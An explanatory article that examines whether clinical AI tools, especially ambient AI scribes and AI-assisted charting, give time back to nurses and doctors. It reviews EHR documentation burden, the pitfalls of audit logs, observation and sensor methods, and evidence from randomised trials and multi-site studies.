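# Does clinical AI return time to nurses and frontline carers?

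## What fills a nurse's shift, and did electronic records change it?

Clinical AI is software that uses machine learning to help health and care staff do their work. For years the term mostly meant programs that estimated a patient's risk or read a scan. Many of the tools that hospitals, clinics and care homes buy now are for paperwork. They turn a conversation into a draft note, a nurse's spoken observations into entries on a form, or a patient's message into a draft reply. The people who sell and buy them promise that staff will spend less time on records and more with patients. Kay Burke, chief nursing informatics officer at UCSF Health in San Francisco, called this aim "back to the bedside" in an article by UC Health, the University of California's hospital group.

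The promise that clinical AI will return time to nurses depends on records taking up a large part of the working day and on software being able to shrink that part. Nurses heard a similar promise when hospitals replaced paper charts with the electronic health record (EHR), the software staff use to read and write patient records. That change is the closest precedent for AI.

Documentation time is the time staff spend writing, editing and filing the record. Direct care is work they do with the patient or resident present, as opposed to record-keeping, preparation and coordination. Researchers differ in how they define both terms, which explains much of the disagreement between published figures.

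### What staff write down, and why

Registered nurses on hospital wards carry much of this work. In *Electronic health record system use and documentation burden* (2024), a study of acute and critical care nurses at one university hospital, researchers divided the nurse's part of the EHR into flowsheets, the medication record, the care plan, notes and navigators. (A navigator is a screen that gathers the forms for one job, such as an admission.)

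Care assistants, who wash, feed and move people in hospitals and care homes, record what each person ate and drank, when they helped someone to the toilet or turned them in bed, and any fall, bruise or change of mood. Home carers log when they arrived and left, which tasks they did, whether the person took their tablets, and anything the next visitor should know. They usually work alone, so the log may be the only account of the visit.

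Staff keep these records for several audiences. The next shift reads them at handover, and doctors and nurses check them for trends, such as falling blood pressure. Inspectors examine them, insurers check bills against them, and hospitals use them to count the falls and pressure sores they report. Medicare, the US public insurance programme for older people, does not pay a hospital extra for a severe pressure sore that developed during the stay, so the skin check at admission can affect payment. Nurses also learn early that a court or complaints panel may assume that unrecorded care was never given.

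Not all of this documentation helps the patient. *Evaluating Nurses' Perceptions of Documentation in the Electronic Health Record* (Jacques, Will and colleagues, 2025) reports on focus groups with 20 nurses at NYU Langone Health in New York. Eight described entering the same finding in several places. Four complained of entries with little clinical point, some of which they felt served mainly to protect the nurse from blame. One example was a mouth assessment required for every patient, which the hospital later limited to patients on ventilators or with a breathing tube through the neck. Requirements also pile up over the years. *Reducing Nursing Documentation Burden 2025* (Tate, 2025), written for the health-IT research firm KLAS, describes nurses as the "shock absorbers" for these growing demands.

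A doctor's record consists mainly of notes, which are prose accounts of what the patient reported, what the examination showed, what the doctor thinks is wrong and the plan. A nurse's record consists mainly of a flowsheet, a grid of structured fields for vital signs, fluids, checks and assessments. Each column is a date and time, each row is an item, and the nurse picks an option or types a value in each cell. A doctor might write one note a day on a ward patient, while the nurse updates the flowsheet throughout the shift. Much of what the nurse enters is never said aloud, so a recording of the bedside conversation contains most of the information in a doctor's note but little of what goes into a flowsheet.

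In an invented but ordinary hour, a nurse with five patients makes about 56 entries in the record. She measures vital signs for two of them and fills in seven fields for each: blood pressure, pulse, breathing rate, temperature, oxygen level, oxygen supply and pain score (14 entries). For another patient, who had a painkiller earlier, she records the new pain score, where it hurts and whether the tablet helped (3). She checks a cannula, the thin tube in a vein, and charts the site, the dressing, the flush and any swelling (4). One patient is due the full shift assessment, which goes through the body system by system (about 24). She enters a drink and a urine volume (2), the position she turned a frail patient to and the state of each heel (3), and a six-part falls score (6). In the same hour she also gives medicines, answers a call bell and responds to a relative's questions.

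In *Quantifying and Visualizing Nursing Flowsheet Documentation Burden in Acute and Critical Care*, Collins, Couture and colleagues (2018) counted the flowsheet entries nurses made by hand in a 12-hour shift. Each nurse made 631 to 875 entries on acute wards and 633 to 689 in intensive care, or one every 0.82 to 1.14 minutes, even though the required minimum was small. The study, supported by the US National Institutes of Health, excluded values that monitors and other devices sent to the record automatically, which made up only 5 to 20% of all entries. Jacques and colleagues cite this count in their own paper, but it is not a measurement of NYU Langone's nurses.

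### How much of the shift the record takes

The time nurses spend on entries cannot be calculated from the number of entries alone. At ten seconds each, 631 to 875 entries would fill 105 to 146 minutes of a shift, and at 20 seconds each they would fill 210 to 292 minutes. To find out how long entries take, researchers have to watch nurses, read the EHR's automatic logs, or ask nurses.

In the same UC Health article as Burke's remark, Donna Wellbaum, chief nursing informatics officer at UCLA Health, said that nurses spend 132 minutes of a 12-hour shift, about 18%, documenting patient information in the EHR. She cited no study and did not say whether the number came from logs, observation or an estimate, or which wards it covers. The article is a case for using AI in nursing. The figure is plausible, but an executive's remark is weak evidence.

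Jacques and colleagues had better data, but their result is less clear. They used time logs from NYU Langone's EHR vendor, which register activity when a nurse clicks, scrolls, types or moves the mouse. The average share of time spent in flowsheets in February 2023 was 31.11%, but it is hard to tell whether this is a share of the whole shift or of the time nurses spent using the software. The abstract gives the figure "per 12-hour shift", which would mean 3 hours and 44 minutes in flowsheets alone, before the medication record, notes or any reading. The results section refers to "average EHR time spent in flowsheets", which could mean a share of software time. Nurses in the focus groups estimated that documentation took anywhere between 10% and 50% of a shift, a range too wide to settle the question.

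The larger reading looks too high beside other measurements. *Interaction Time with Electronic Health Records* (Pinevich, Clark and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 18 studies of clinicians' time in the EHR, only three of which looked at nurses alone. In the two that used observers, nurses spent an average of 22% of the shift on the EHR, including reading and navigating. That is about 2 hours and 40 minutes of a 12-hour shift, and 31% of it would be 49 minutes. The share varied widely, with computer work taking 29.8% of nurses' time at one American hospital and 18.6% at another in the same health system. In the third study, nurses estimated their own time, and their mean answer was 56.6%, roughly two and a half times the observed average. Their answers ranged from 25% to 98%.

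The share of a shift that nurses spend on records depends on whether reading counts as well as data entry, and on whether the total is divided by task time or shift length. In *Implications for Virtual Nursing Role Development in Acute Nursing Care*, by Sumner, Chew and colleagues (2026), observers followed nurses through 48 complete shifts on three general medicine wards in Singapore. On a day shift, registered nurses spent 117 minutes entering data and 104 minutes reading records without entering anything. The observers timed simultaneous tasks separately, so average task times added up to 834 minutes in a 690-minute shift. Data entry was therefore 14% of task time but 17% of the shift. With reading included, the shares rise to 26% of task time and about 32% of the shift.

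How a study defines documentation affects the figure as much as the arithmetic does. A time-and-motion study in the Welsh health service, cited in *Recognising and responding to clinical deterioration in acute hospitals* (2026), put nurses' documentation at only 10.6%, but its observers recorded some record work under "admin and clerical", "handover" or "observing physical symptoms". *Time Savings Through an AI Speech Assistant for Nursing Documentation* (2026), which timed nurses in German care homes, also counted walking to the office to chart, waiting for a free computer and logging in. An EHR log would miss nearly all of that time because the nurse is not yet using the software. A tool that runs on a phone in the corridor could therefore save a lot of time by the German definition and almost none as measured by a log.

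Estimates of direct care also depend on how researchers define it. In Singapore, registered nurses spent 30% of their task time on direct care by day and 42% at night. Enrolled nurses, who do more of the bathing, feeding and toileting, spent 46% and 61%. Sumner and colleagues counted breaks and staff education as indirect care, which lowers the direct share. *How Is Registered Nursing Time Used?* (2026), an observational study of Italian medical and surgical wards, put direct care at about 45% of recorded activity time. Estimates in the literature surveyed in *Nursing Workload and Optimal Staffing in Medical and Surgical Wards* (2026) range from 20% to 54%, partly because some researchers count only face-to-face contact while others include any activity that adds value for the patient. In *How much time do nurses have for patients?* (2011), Westbrook and colleagues instead recorded who was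 with the nurse during each task. Nurses spent 37% of their time with patients, about 3.1 hours of an 8.5-hour shift, and the share had not changed significantly two years later. They completed 72 tasks an hour, so many of these contacts were short.

The Singapore figures also show the most time that better documentation software could save. Registered nurses there had 587 minutes of indirect tasks on a day shift. Software that eliminated data entry would still leave 470. Halving data entry would free just under an hour, minus the time nurses spend checking what the software wrote. Talking with colleagues took 134 minutes, more than data entry did, and charting software does not reduce that time.

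An hour would still be worth having, because patients fare worse when nurses have less time for each of them. *Nurse staffing and education and hospital mortality in nine European countries* (Aiken et al., 2014) combined discharge records for more than 420,000 surgical patients in 300 hospitals with a survey of the hospitals' nurses. Each additional patient per nurse was associated with a 7% rise in the odds that a patient would die within 30 days of admission. The study is observational, and hospitals with more nurses may differ in other ways that help patients. It also measured staffing rather than charting time, so it doesn't show how many lives an hour less of charting would save.

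### What happened when computers replaced paper

In 2009, the US Congress passed the HITECH Act, which gave hospitals financial incentives to adopt electronic health records (EHRs). Jacques and colleagues cite an adoption rate of 98.3%. Supporters expected EHRs to speed up access to information and reduce writing, leaving more time for patients.

A review of studies published up to January 2004 found 11 that compared nurses' documentation time on paper and on computer. Across whole shifts, bedside terminals cut documentation time by 24.5% on average, and desktop computers at the nurses' station cut it by 23.5%. The desktop average means very little, because it combined one study in which documentation time fell by 45% with another in which it rose by 31%. The three studies that timed documentation per patient all found increases, from 7.7% to 128.4%. The largest increase came with a handheld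 device on which nurses scored people's daily functioning at home. Several of the studies covered only ten or twelve nurses.

One intensive care unit in that early literature did gain time for care. An observer watched ten nurses before and after the unit installed a new information system, which took readings straight from the bedside monitors and results from the laboratory. Time spent on documentation fell by more than 30%, about an hour in every eight-hour shift, and the nurses spent that time on direct care such as taking vital signs, giving medicines and changing dressings. *The effect of nursing participation*, a case study of an intensive care system in a Chinese hospital, also attributes savings to automatic capture, which replaced about 30 minutes of copying down monitor readings per shift, though this evidence comes partly from nurses' own estimates. Both systems removed entries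 that nurses used to make, rather than helping them type faster. Most wards have fewer such entries to remove, because monitors can't record observations such as whether a patient's heel is red.

Later studies suggest instead that electronic records increased documentation time. *The impact of electronic health record systems on clinical documentation times* (Baumann and colleagues, 2018) reviewed studies from 2005 to 2015, including only those with at least 40 hours of direct observation, which excluded self-reports. Nurses spent 9% of their workload on documentation before electronic records (95% confidence interval 6 to 12%) and 23% after (15 to 32%). Doctors' share rose from 16% to 28%.

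This comparison is weak evidence against electronic records. Of the 28 studies, 17 observed hospitals before an EHR, nine after one, and only two covered both periods. The before and after figures therefore come mostly from different hospitals, with different wards, staffing and definitions of documentation. Any general growth in what nurses had to record would look like an effect of the software. Few researchers followed staff for long, and two studies gave some sign that documentation time may drop again once people know the system.

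The two reviews measured different things, so averaging them would not show that computers made no difference. Most of the early studies compared paper with a computer in a single setting, over a short span. Baumann and colleagues compared the share of the working day spent on records in hospitals over a decade. Each entry could have become quicker while the number of entries grew, so that nurses spent more of the shift on records overall. Neither review can prove that this happened, but it fits what Tate describes and the pace that Collins and colleagues found, with nurses charting far beyond the required minimum.

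Literature reviews give mixed results on whether information technology saves nurses time on documentation. *Impact of Information and Communication Technologies on Nursing Care* (2017) gathered 23 reviews, seven of which dealt with documentation time. Six of the seven contained evidence of savings, six of losses and three of no effect, often within the same review. The findings are more favourable in places that used paper records until recently. *The Impact of Electronic Health Records on Nurses and Nursing Care* (2026), which covers low- and middle-income countries, lists seven studies that reported savings in documentation time, alongside gains in legibility and completeness. As a scoping review, it maps the published research but does not establish how large the savings were.

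### Cutting clicks without AI

Hospitals have since tried to recover some of this time by redesigning the record, and their results provide a baseline for judging AI tools. At UCHealth in Colorado, EHR reports had shown that nurses spent over 30% of a 12-hour shift in the software. According to EHRIntelligence, a trade publication, a task force there trimmed the acute care flowsheets and cut documentation by 18 minutes per shift. It needed agreement from the legal, risk and compliance departments, which suggests that their concerns were part of why the fields had accumulated. Sutter Health in California retrained about 12,000 nurses on shorter flowsheets, and *Sutter Health saves nurses 400K EHR clicks a day*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports a 24% drop in flowsheet documentation. The 18-minute and 24% figures both come from the organisations that made the changes.

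The flowsheet macro is a more direct precursor of AI charting. A nurse sets up a group of values in advance, such as normal assessment findings, and one click fills all the fields. Will, Jacques and colleagues (2025) studied macros at NYU Langone, which encouraged nurses to build their own, in *Improving Nurse Documentation Time via an Electronic Health Record Documentation Efficiency Tool*. They used EHR logs from each nurse's first and last shifts in the evaluation period. In linear regressions with control variables, macro use was associated with less time in flowsheets (coefficient −0.291, confidence interval −0.342 to −0.240) and in the EHR as a whole (−0.269, −0.390 to −0.147). Medical-surgical, critical care and obstetric units showed savings in flowsheet time, while emergency and rehabilitation units showed no significant effect.

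The total for the whole EHR is the more useful result because it suggests that the time saved in flowsheets was not simply spent on another screen. The abstract does not give the saving in minutes, and it labels the coefficients "adjusted odds ratios", which linear regression does not produce and which can never be negative. Nurses also chose whether to use macros, and those who did may have been quicker with software anyway, or may have sped up between the first shift and the last for other reasons. Six of the seven researchers work in NYU Langone's own health informatics department, though the study had no outside funding. On this evidence, macros probably save some time on some wards, but the amount is unknown.

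A poster from Vanderbilt University Medical Center estimates that macros for hourly reassessments can save an intensive care nurse 221 clicks per patient per shift, or 5,304 clicks a month for a nurse with two patients and three shifts a week. The poster converts this to 88.5 minutes a month, assuming about one second per click. That is a little more than seven minutes per shift. Houston Methodist, a hospital group in Texas, told its staff that macros had saved over 197,000 clicks in one October. At one second per click, that is about 55 hours, shared among all the inpatient nurses who used the macros.

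One click can also fill in rows the nurse never looked at. Houston Methodist's notice reminded nurses that they remain responsible for everything under their name and should validate each macro and adjust it for the patient. Doing this properly uses some of the time saved, and activity logs like NYU Langone's may not count that time if the nurse reads without touching the mouse.

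## What counts as time returned, and how is it measured?

The claim that a tool saves time can mean that a task got faster, that total work fell, or that the freed time went to a purpose the organisation had chosen, such as direct care, proper breaks or finishing on time. People often confuse these claims, but a study can support one without supporting the others. Houston Methodist counted clicks and NYU Langone counted minutes in the software, but neither counted minutes with patients, which hospitals say they want from clinical AI.

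*Impact of an Ambient AI Scribe Among Clinicians and Patients* (Tan, 2026) reports a small study of an AI scribe, software that records a clinical conversation and drafts the note for the clinician to check and sign. The study involved nine clinicians at a large teaching hospital in Singapore that had developed the scribe in-house. Observers timed 169 consultations, some with the scribe and some without. Documentation time fell from 5.3 to 4.5 minutes per consultation with the scribe. The whole cycle of preparing, seeing the patient and writing up took 13.7 minutes without the scribe and 13.2 with it, a difference that chance could easily explain (p = 0.57). Documentation got faster, but the study provides no good evidence that total work fell.

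This is probably because clinicians did much of their documentation with the patient in the room. Without the scribe, the consultation itself took an average of 11.5 of the 13.7 minutes, leaving only 2.2 minutes before and after it, so at least three of the 5.3 minutes of documentation must have happened during the consultation. Typing less does not shorten a consultation if the patient still has things to discuss. Eye contact did rise from 69.6% to 77.1% of the time, so the scribe improved attention to patients but freed very few minutes.

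### The sum for one shift

The accounting for any of these tools is a subtraction:

net time saved = time saved on drafting − checking − correction − capture work − work passed to others

Returned time is the part of the net that reaches the stated purpose.

Checking means comparing the draft with what happened, and correction means fixing the draft. They are worth separating because a more accurate tool needs less correction but not necessarily less checking. The nurse still has to read every entry to find the wrong one. Capture work is what staff do to get information into the software, such as speaking findings aloud, asking for the patient's consent, and unlocking and charging the device. Work passed to others includes a colleague filling in gaps on the next shift.

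The following shift and all its numbers are invented. A ward nurse on a 12-hour day shift uses AI charting, which turns what she says into draft entries in the record's structured fields.

| Item | How the invented figure arises | Minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Time saved on drafting | Typing falls from 120 minutes to 60 | +60 |
| Checking | 240 draft entries at 4 seconds each | −16 |
| Correction | 12 entries to fix at 30 seconds each | −6 |
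| Capture work | 20 recordings at 36 seconds each | −12 |
| Work passed to others | The night nurse fills in missing fields | −5 |
| Net time saved | | 21 |

The day nurse saves 26 minutes, because the last five minutes of work fall to the night nurse. Suppose she spends ten of the 26 with patients, six on a meal break she would otherwise have cut short, and ten on phone calls and looking for equipment. If the hospital bought the tool to increase direct care, the returned time is ten minutes, or only five if the night nurse would otherwise have been with a patient when she filled in those fields. In either case, the vendor could truthfully advertise that the tool halved typing time.

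The net saving is also sensitive to checking time. If checking took eight seconds per entry instead of four, it would take 32 minutes and the net saving would be five minutes. An evaluation therefore needs an instrument that can distinguish four seconds of reading from eight, which is difficult with the usual ones.

### Audit logs

An audit log is the EHR's automatic record of user actions. Certified EHRs in the United States have to keep at least one, so the data take little extra effort to collect and cover every shift. But the log only lists time-stamped events, and anyone using it to measure time has to infer what happened between them. If a nurse opens a screen and clicks again three minutes later, she may have been reading or in another room.

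Analysts measure active time in an electronic health record (EHR) using an idle cut-off, a gap after which they assume the user has stopped working. Rule, Melnick and Apathy (2022), in *Using event logs to observe interactions with electronic health records*, reviewed 102 studies and found little agreement on how long the cut-off should be. Epic, a large American EHR vendor, uses five seconds. Its rival Cerner counts actions less than 45 seconds apart as continuous use, and also counts any minute with enough typing, clicking or mouse movement. Researchers who worked from the raw logs chose cut-offs between 30 seconds and five minutes. Only 34 of the 58 studies that measured active use included a definition of it.

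This choice can greatly change the measured saving from AI charting. Suppose the nurse in the example checks her 240 entries on 24 screens, reading each screen for 40 seconds without touching the mouse. Epic's rule would count at most two of those 16 minutes, while Cerner's would count all 16. If the log captures all her typing and corrections, the same shift shows a saving of 52 minutes on Epic and 38 on Cerner. The true net saving is 21 minutes. Both figures leave out the recordings she made on a phone and the night nurse's five minutes, which appear under a different login.

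The same error occurs with real logs. *Measuring Electronic Health Record Use in the Pediatric ICU* (Sinha, Stevens and colleagues, 2021) compared logs with screen recordings of 31 doctors and advanced practice staff at a children's hospital at Stanford. Over 91 days of use, the two sources agreed closely on the time between logging in and logging out, with a median of 61 minutes a day in the logs and 63 in the recordings (correlation 0.98). But estimating active time from the logs with a one-minute cut-off gave a median of 10 minutes, against 47 in the recordings.

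The 47 is probably somewhat high, because the researchers counted a pause as idle only if it ended in an automatic lockout, which took five to 15 minutes. Even so, a shortfall that large means the cut-off discarded a lot of real work. The two estimates of active time correlated at 0.72, but a log like this can separate heavy users from light ones while getting almost everyone's minutes wrong. A high correlation is therefore little reassurance to a hospital that wants to know how many minutes it has gained.

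A psychiatric hospital in Toronto checked the accuracy of its EHR logs. For *Accuracy of Physician Electronic Health Record Usage Analytics using Clinical Test Cases*, a research assistant logged in as a fictitious doctor, worked through ten scripted test runs over three days and timed each step. The figures that the vendor, Cerner, supplied for the same account differed from these timings by 9 to 60%. Total time in the EHR was off by less than 20%, but documentation and chart review were off by 57 to 60% on one of the three days. One cause was that time spent writing a note inside a larger page could be logged under a different part of the chart.

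The Toronto team advised comparing percentage changes before and after a project rather than relying on the absolute minutes. That works if the log is wrong by the same proportion both times. It is much less safe for AI documentation, which replaces typing with silent reading, because logs record typing well and silent reading badly. Part of the apparent saving would then be work the log no longer records.

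Logs are better at recording when something happened. *Evaluating the Impact of a Point-of-Care Cardiometabolic Clinical Decision Support Tool* compared log times with observers' notes for 101 clinic visits. For events such as check-in or the doctor logging in, the average difference was about a minute or less. The logs captured all of the doctors' log-ins, while the observers missed about a quarter of them.

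There is much less evidence for nurses. Only eight of the 102 studies in Rule and colleagues' review reported any validation of their measures, and all 40 that relied solely on vendors' ready-made measures covered only doctors and advanced practice staff. At UPMC, a hospital group in Pittsburgh, observers followed 79 nurses. *Technological innovation for workload allocation in nursing care management*, a review, reports that the EHR activity they saw agreed with the time stamps from Cerner's analytics platform, the product that did poorly on some of the Toronto tests. However, the UPMC nurses were typing and reading in the ordinary way, and the time stamps might not match observed activity once software drafts the entries.

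### Observers, memory and room sensors

In a time-and-motion study, an observer times tasks as staff perform them. This is the only common method that captures everything in the formula, including the time a nurse spends talking to her phone, walking to a computer, or asking a colleague to finish something. It is labour-intensive, as UPMC needed 11 trained observers to follow its 79 nurses for one shift each. Observers also miss work done after they leave. For *Quantifying and Visualizing Emergency Physician Workflow*, researchers watched emergency doctors on shift, then used EHR logs to estimate the time they spent in the record afterwards. They had to exclude one doctor whose later activity seemed to be administrative, because they could not distinguish it from patient care in the log.

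People may also behave differently when they are watched (the Hawthorne effect). In *Identifying heterogeneity in the Hawthorne effect on hand hygiene observation*, compliance with hand-washing rules was 24 percentage points higher when staff knew about the observers than when the observers were covert. Time use may be less sensitive to being watched. *Validation of the Work Observation Method By Activity Timing (WOMBAT) method* found that critical care staff did not avoid socialising at the start of an observation, when they would be most aware of the observer, but this test would miss a change that lasted the whole session.

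Hand-washing is probably the better guide to how observation affects checking time in the formula, because staff know they are supposed to check what the AI wrote, just as they know they are supposed to wash their hands. A nurse may read every entry while being observed but accept them all unread on an ordinary day. Observation could then overstate checking time, understate the saving, and make the tool look safer than it is in daily use.

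Asking staff is the cheapest way to measure time but the least reliable for counting minutes. Nurses in the UPMC study overestimated both their time in the EHR and their time caring for patients, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Nurses spend roughly 33% of shift using technology*. Their patients reported an average of 74 minutes with their nurse, while observers recorded 40. Pinevich and colleagues also found a gap between estimated and observed EHR time, and in German care homes the savings staff reported from an AI tool differed from those observers timed. Staff who overestimate how long a task takes can easily overestimate the time saved on it.

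Staff recollection is not always so inaccurate. Lucet, Laouenan and colleagues (2012), in *Electronic Sensors for Assessing Interactions between Healthcare Workers and Patients*, asked staff in two Paris hospitals how long they had spent with a particular patient on a day in the past week. The median answer was 10.0 minutes, against 6.8 from sensors in the rooms. Because the difference was not statistically significant, the researchers concluded that staff perceptions were accurate. That is weak evidence of accuracy, since there were only 26 interviews and the median answer was nearly 50% higher than the sensor figure.

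Room sensors can measure time at the bedside, but they make errors. Staff wear a badge that sends out a signal every few seconds, and a receiver in each room picks it up. One American system, described in *Nursing Workflow Change in a COVID-19 Inpatient Unit*, needs a clear line of sight between the badge and the sensor, so a nurse who turns her back can appear to leave and come back. The researchers had to join these fragments into single visits. In the Paris study, staff standing outside an open door could register as being inside. Lucet and colleagues could match only 28 of 67 observation periods to sensor data, partly because some staff had not joined the study or were not carrying the device. In those 28 periods, the median visit lasted 2.5 minutes by sensor and 2.0 minutes by observation.

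Cannaby, Carter and Hoe (2021), in *The feasibility and validity of using a real time location system*, compared badge readings with an observer's timings for four nurses over 23 ten-minute blocks. The mean difference was one minute per block, and the badges tended to give the longer time. They called this good agreement. It is accurate enough to compare a busy ward with a quiet one, but an error of one minute in ten matters when the expected gain is 20 minutes in a 12-hour shift.

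The main advantage of indoor positioning is that it can cover more shifts than observers can. *Tracking Day Shift Nurses' Work Patterns Using an Indoor Positioning System* recorded 153 day shifts on one Japanese ward in two weeks, without an investigator entering the ward during a shift. Sumner and colleagues' observers in Singapore recorded 48 shifts.

But a badge shows only where the nurse is, and AI charting changes what she does there. The nurses in *Nurses' Time Allocation and Multitasking of Nursing Activities* (2018) charted mostly at the nursing station. If a voice tool moves that work to the bedside, the badges will record more time with patients even if the nurse spends all the extra time dictating. Some patients may like having her there, and she may notice things she would otherwise have missed. An evaluation that counts those minutes as returned to direct care should still identify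 them as charting.

### Minutes per eight scheduled patient hours

Most large studies of AI scribes use electronic health record (EHR) logs. They divide a clinician's minutes in the EHR by her scheduled patient hours, then multiply by eight, so that a doctor with two clinics a week can be compared fairly with one who has eight. *Cluster Analysis of Primary Care Physician Phenotypes for Electronic Health Record Use* defines the main versions of this measure as total EHR time, time on notes, and "work outside of work", meaning EHR time outside scheduled patient hours.

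Rotenstein, Holmgren and colleagues (2026), in *Changes in Clinician Time Expenditure and Visit Quantity*, studied 8,581 clinicians at five American academic health systems, 1,809 of whom received an AI scribe. Before they received it, these adopters spent 7.36 hours in the EHR for every eight scheduled patient hours. Of that total, 3.53 hours fell outside scheduled time, including evenings and unscheduled days, so it does not mean they were at the keyboard for 92% of each appointment. With the scribe, their documentation time fell by 16.0 minutes per eight scheduled hours relative to colleagues without one, which comes to eight minutes on a day with a four-hour clinic.

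The measure becomes less reliable when booked appointments are a small part of the job. Before adopting the scribe, the 37 resident physicians (doctors in specialist training) spent 14.02 hours in the EHR per eight scheduled hours. They saw only about nine clinic patients a week, and their other work in the record probably inflated the figure.

Ward nurses have no booked appointments, so there is no sensible denominator. The standard definitions of after-hours work don't suit them either. One of Epic's measures counts everything between 7 pm and 7 am, which is exactly the night shift on many wards, so all of a night nurse's charting would count as after-hours work. Cerner's version runs from 6 pm to 6 am and adds the whole weekend.

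Ward nurses' time is better measured in minutes per shift and minutes per patient per shift. An evaluation should report both, because a nurse with six patients will usually chart more than a nurse with four. Measuring after-hours work means matching the log to the roster to see how long each nurse kept charting after the shift was due to end. Home carers, like clinic doctors, have booked visits, so minutes per visit would suit them.

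### Counting the same minutes twice

The formula starts from time saved on drafting, but logs rarely measure drafting alone. They record time in the note or flowsheet, which includes any checking and correction the clinician did there. An evaluator who subtracts that checking time from the fall in note time therefore deducts it twice.

Treating the fall in note time as the net saving is also a mistake. EHR logs sort minutes by screen, according to *System-Level Factors and Time Spent on Electronic Health Records*. If a doctor leaves the draft to check a number against a blood result, those minutes count as chart review. The log omits time spent explaining the recording to a patient.

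In Rotenstein and colleagues' study, documentation time fell by 16.0 minutes but total EHR time fell by only 13.4, so 2.6 minutes may have moved to other work in the EHR. The researchers suggest that clinicians used some of the saved time to review documentation or answer patients' messages, though they did not measure where it went. The confidence intervals overlap (13.7 to 18.3 minutes for documentation and 9.1 to 17.7 for the total), so the gap could also be due to chance. After-hours time fell by 3.1 minutes, which was not statistically significant. The total already includes this figure, so adding it would count the time twice.

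The amount left to subtract depends on the starting figure. For the invented shift, the log showed a saving of 52 minutes under Epic's five-second rule, with the six minutes of correction and two of the 16 minutes of checking already deducted. Subtracting the other 14 minutes of checking, the 12 minutes of capture work and the night nurse's five minutes leaves 21. Under Cerner's rule the log showed 38 minutes, with all the checking already deducted as well, so subtracting the capture work and the night nurse's time also leaves 21. A hospital can do this sum only if it knows its vendor's cut-off and has sent someone to the ward to time the work that the log leaves out.

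## Do AI scribes save time for doctors and nurse practitioners?

The best evidence on whether clinical AI saves time comes from studies of AI scribes, including two randomised trials. Most participants were doctors seeing outpatients. A minority were nurse practitioners, who are nurses trained and licensed to diagnose and prescribe, or physician assistants, who do similar work but trained in medicine rather than nursing. American studies usually group these two professions as advanced practice clinicians. Both professions write the same kind of prose notes as doctors, so a scribe is much more useful to them than to a ward nurse whose record is a flowsheet.

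### From conversation to signed note

*Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden* (Preiksaitis, Alvarez and colleagues, 2026) describes how doctors in Stanford's emergency department used a typical AI scribe, Microsoft's DAX Copilot. The doctor tells the patient about the recording and starts it in the EHR's phone app. Speech recognition software transcribes the audio, and a language model turns the transcript into a draft note. The draft appears in the record within minutes of the end of the recording, split into history, physical examination, results, and assessment and plan. The doctor reads it, corrects it, adds whatever nobody said aloud, and signs it. A standard passage in the note states that the doctor informed the patient and reviewed the text.

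The software saves time at one of these steps, writing the first draft. Starting the recording and explaining it to the patient add work, though patients seldom object. In *A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence* (Afshar and Baumann, 2026), 99.92% of patients at the University of Wisconsin agreed and 22 declined.

In *Evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence scribes on clinical documentation*, a simulation of primary care visits, clinicians spent 36.3% of the encounter on documentation without a scribe and 11.2% with one, a cut of 69%. The encounters did not get significantly shorter. Savings in real clinics have been much smaller. Simulations leave out most of what slows a real clinic down, such as patients raising a second problem as they leave, and the clinicians in them use the scribe every time because the experiment requires it.

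### Two randomised trials

Researchers at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) ran the larger trial, *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025). They randomly assigned 238 outpatient physicians from 14 specialties to use DAX Copilot, use a rival product called Nabla, or work as usual. The main outcome was the change in the time each physician spent writing notes. The trial ran from 4 November 2024 to 3 January 2025. UCLA's department of medicine helped fund it.

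Physicians with Nabla cut their writing time by 9.5% relative to the control group (95% confidence interval 1.8 to 17.2%). With DAX the cut was 1.7%, and the interval ran from a 9.4% fall to a 5.9% rise, so the trial found no reliable change. These results don't establish that Nabla saves more time than DAX, because the main results compare each scribe with the control group, and the two intervals overlap so much that chance could account for the difference between the scribes.

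American physicians spend an average of 2.3 hours on documentation for every eight hours of patient care, according to a national estimate that Rotenstein and colleagues cite. The clinicians in their study spent 2.68 hours before they got a scribe. If UCLA's physicians were similar, a 9.5% saving comes to between 13 and 15 minutes on a day with eight hours of booked patients, with an uncertainty range of about three to 28 minutes. The DAX figure comes to two or three minutes.

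These are averages over all of a physician's visits, but physicians used the scribe in only 29.5% of visits with Nabla and 33.5% with DAX. If the whole Nabla saving came from the visits with a scribe, and those notes were of ordinary length, each note took about 32% less time to write. That figure may not hold for every visit, because physicians decided when to switch the scribe on and probably chose the visits where they expected it to help. The other 70% may have been short follow-ups with a ready-made template, or conversations that a recording would not capture well, and a scribe could save much less time there.

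Practitioners in the Wisconsin trial used the scribe far more, for a median of 71% of their notes. It was a stepped-wedge trial, in which everyone eventually gets the tool, each starting at a randomly assigned time. The researchers split 66 practitioners into three waves of 22, 21 and 23, and compared the periods before and after each wave started, adjusting for changes over time that affected everyone. The group included 48 physicians, 13 physician assistants and only five nurse practitioners, too few to draw separate conclusions about nurse practitioners. The hospital and the US National Institutes of Health funded the trial. The hospital bought the software from Abridge on ordinary commercial terms, and Abridge did not fund the study.

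With the scribe, practitioners spent about 20 minutes less on notes per eight-hour day (0.34 hours, interval 0.25 to 0.43). Their work outside scheduled hours fell by about 11 minutes (0.19 hours), but the interval for that estimate reached zero. The two savings overlap, so they can't be added.

Both figures come from an analysis that excludes the top 0.5% of observations for time in notes and the top 3% for after-hours work. Afshar and Baumann attribute these outliers to the conversion to a standard eight-hour day, which can exaggerate the hours of anyone with little clinic time. Excluding them is sensible, and the saving in note time remained, but the fall in after-hours work was no longer statistically significant. The claim that scribes reduce after-hours work therefore depends on a small share of extreme observations.

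Wisconsin's practitioners were also a favourable group for the tool. To join, they had to be willing to use it, complete the training, see at least 20 patients a week, own an Apple device, and give up any human scribe they already had. The random order of the waves makes the comparison fair for people like these, but it doesn't show what would happen if a hospital gave the tool to colleagues who had not asked for it.

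### Five health systems

The study by Rotenstein and colleagues is much larger but not randomised. It covers Mass General Brigham, Emory, Yale New Haven, and the University of California's San Francisco and Davis systems, which used DAX, Abridge and a third product, Ambience. The savings already reported, 16.0 minutes of documentation and 13.4 minutes of total EHR time per eight scheduled patient hours, are cuts of about 10% and 3%. After-hours work did not change significantly. Anyone who received access counted as an "adopter", even if they hardly used the software, so the averages estimate the savings from giving clinicians access, whether or not they use it.

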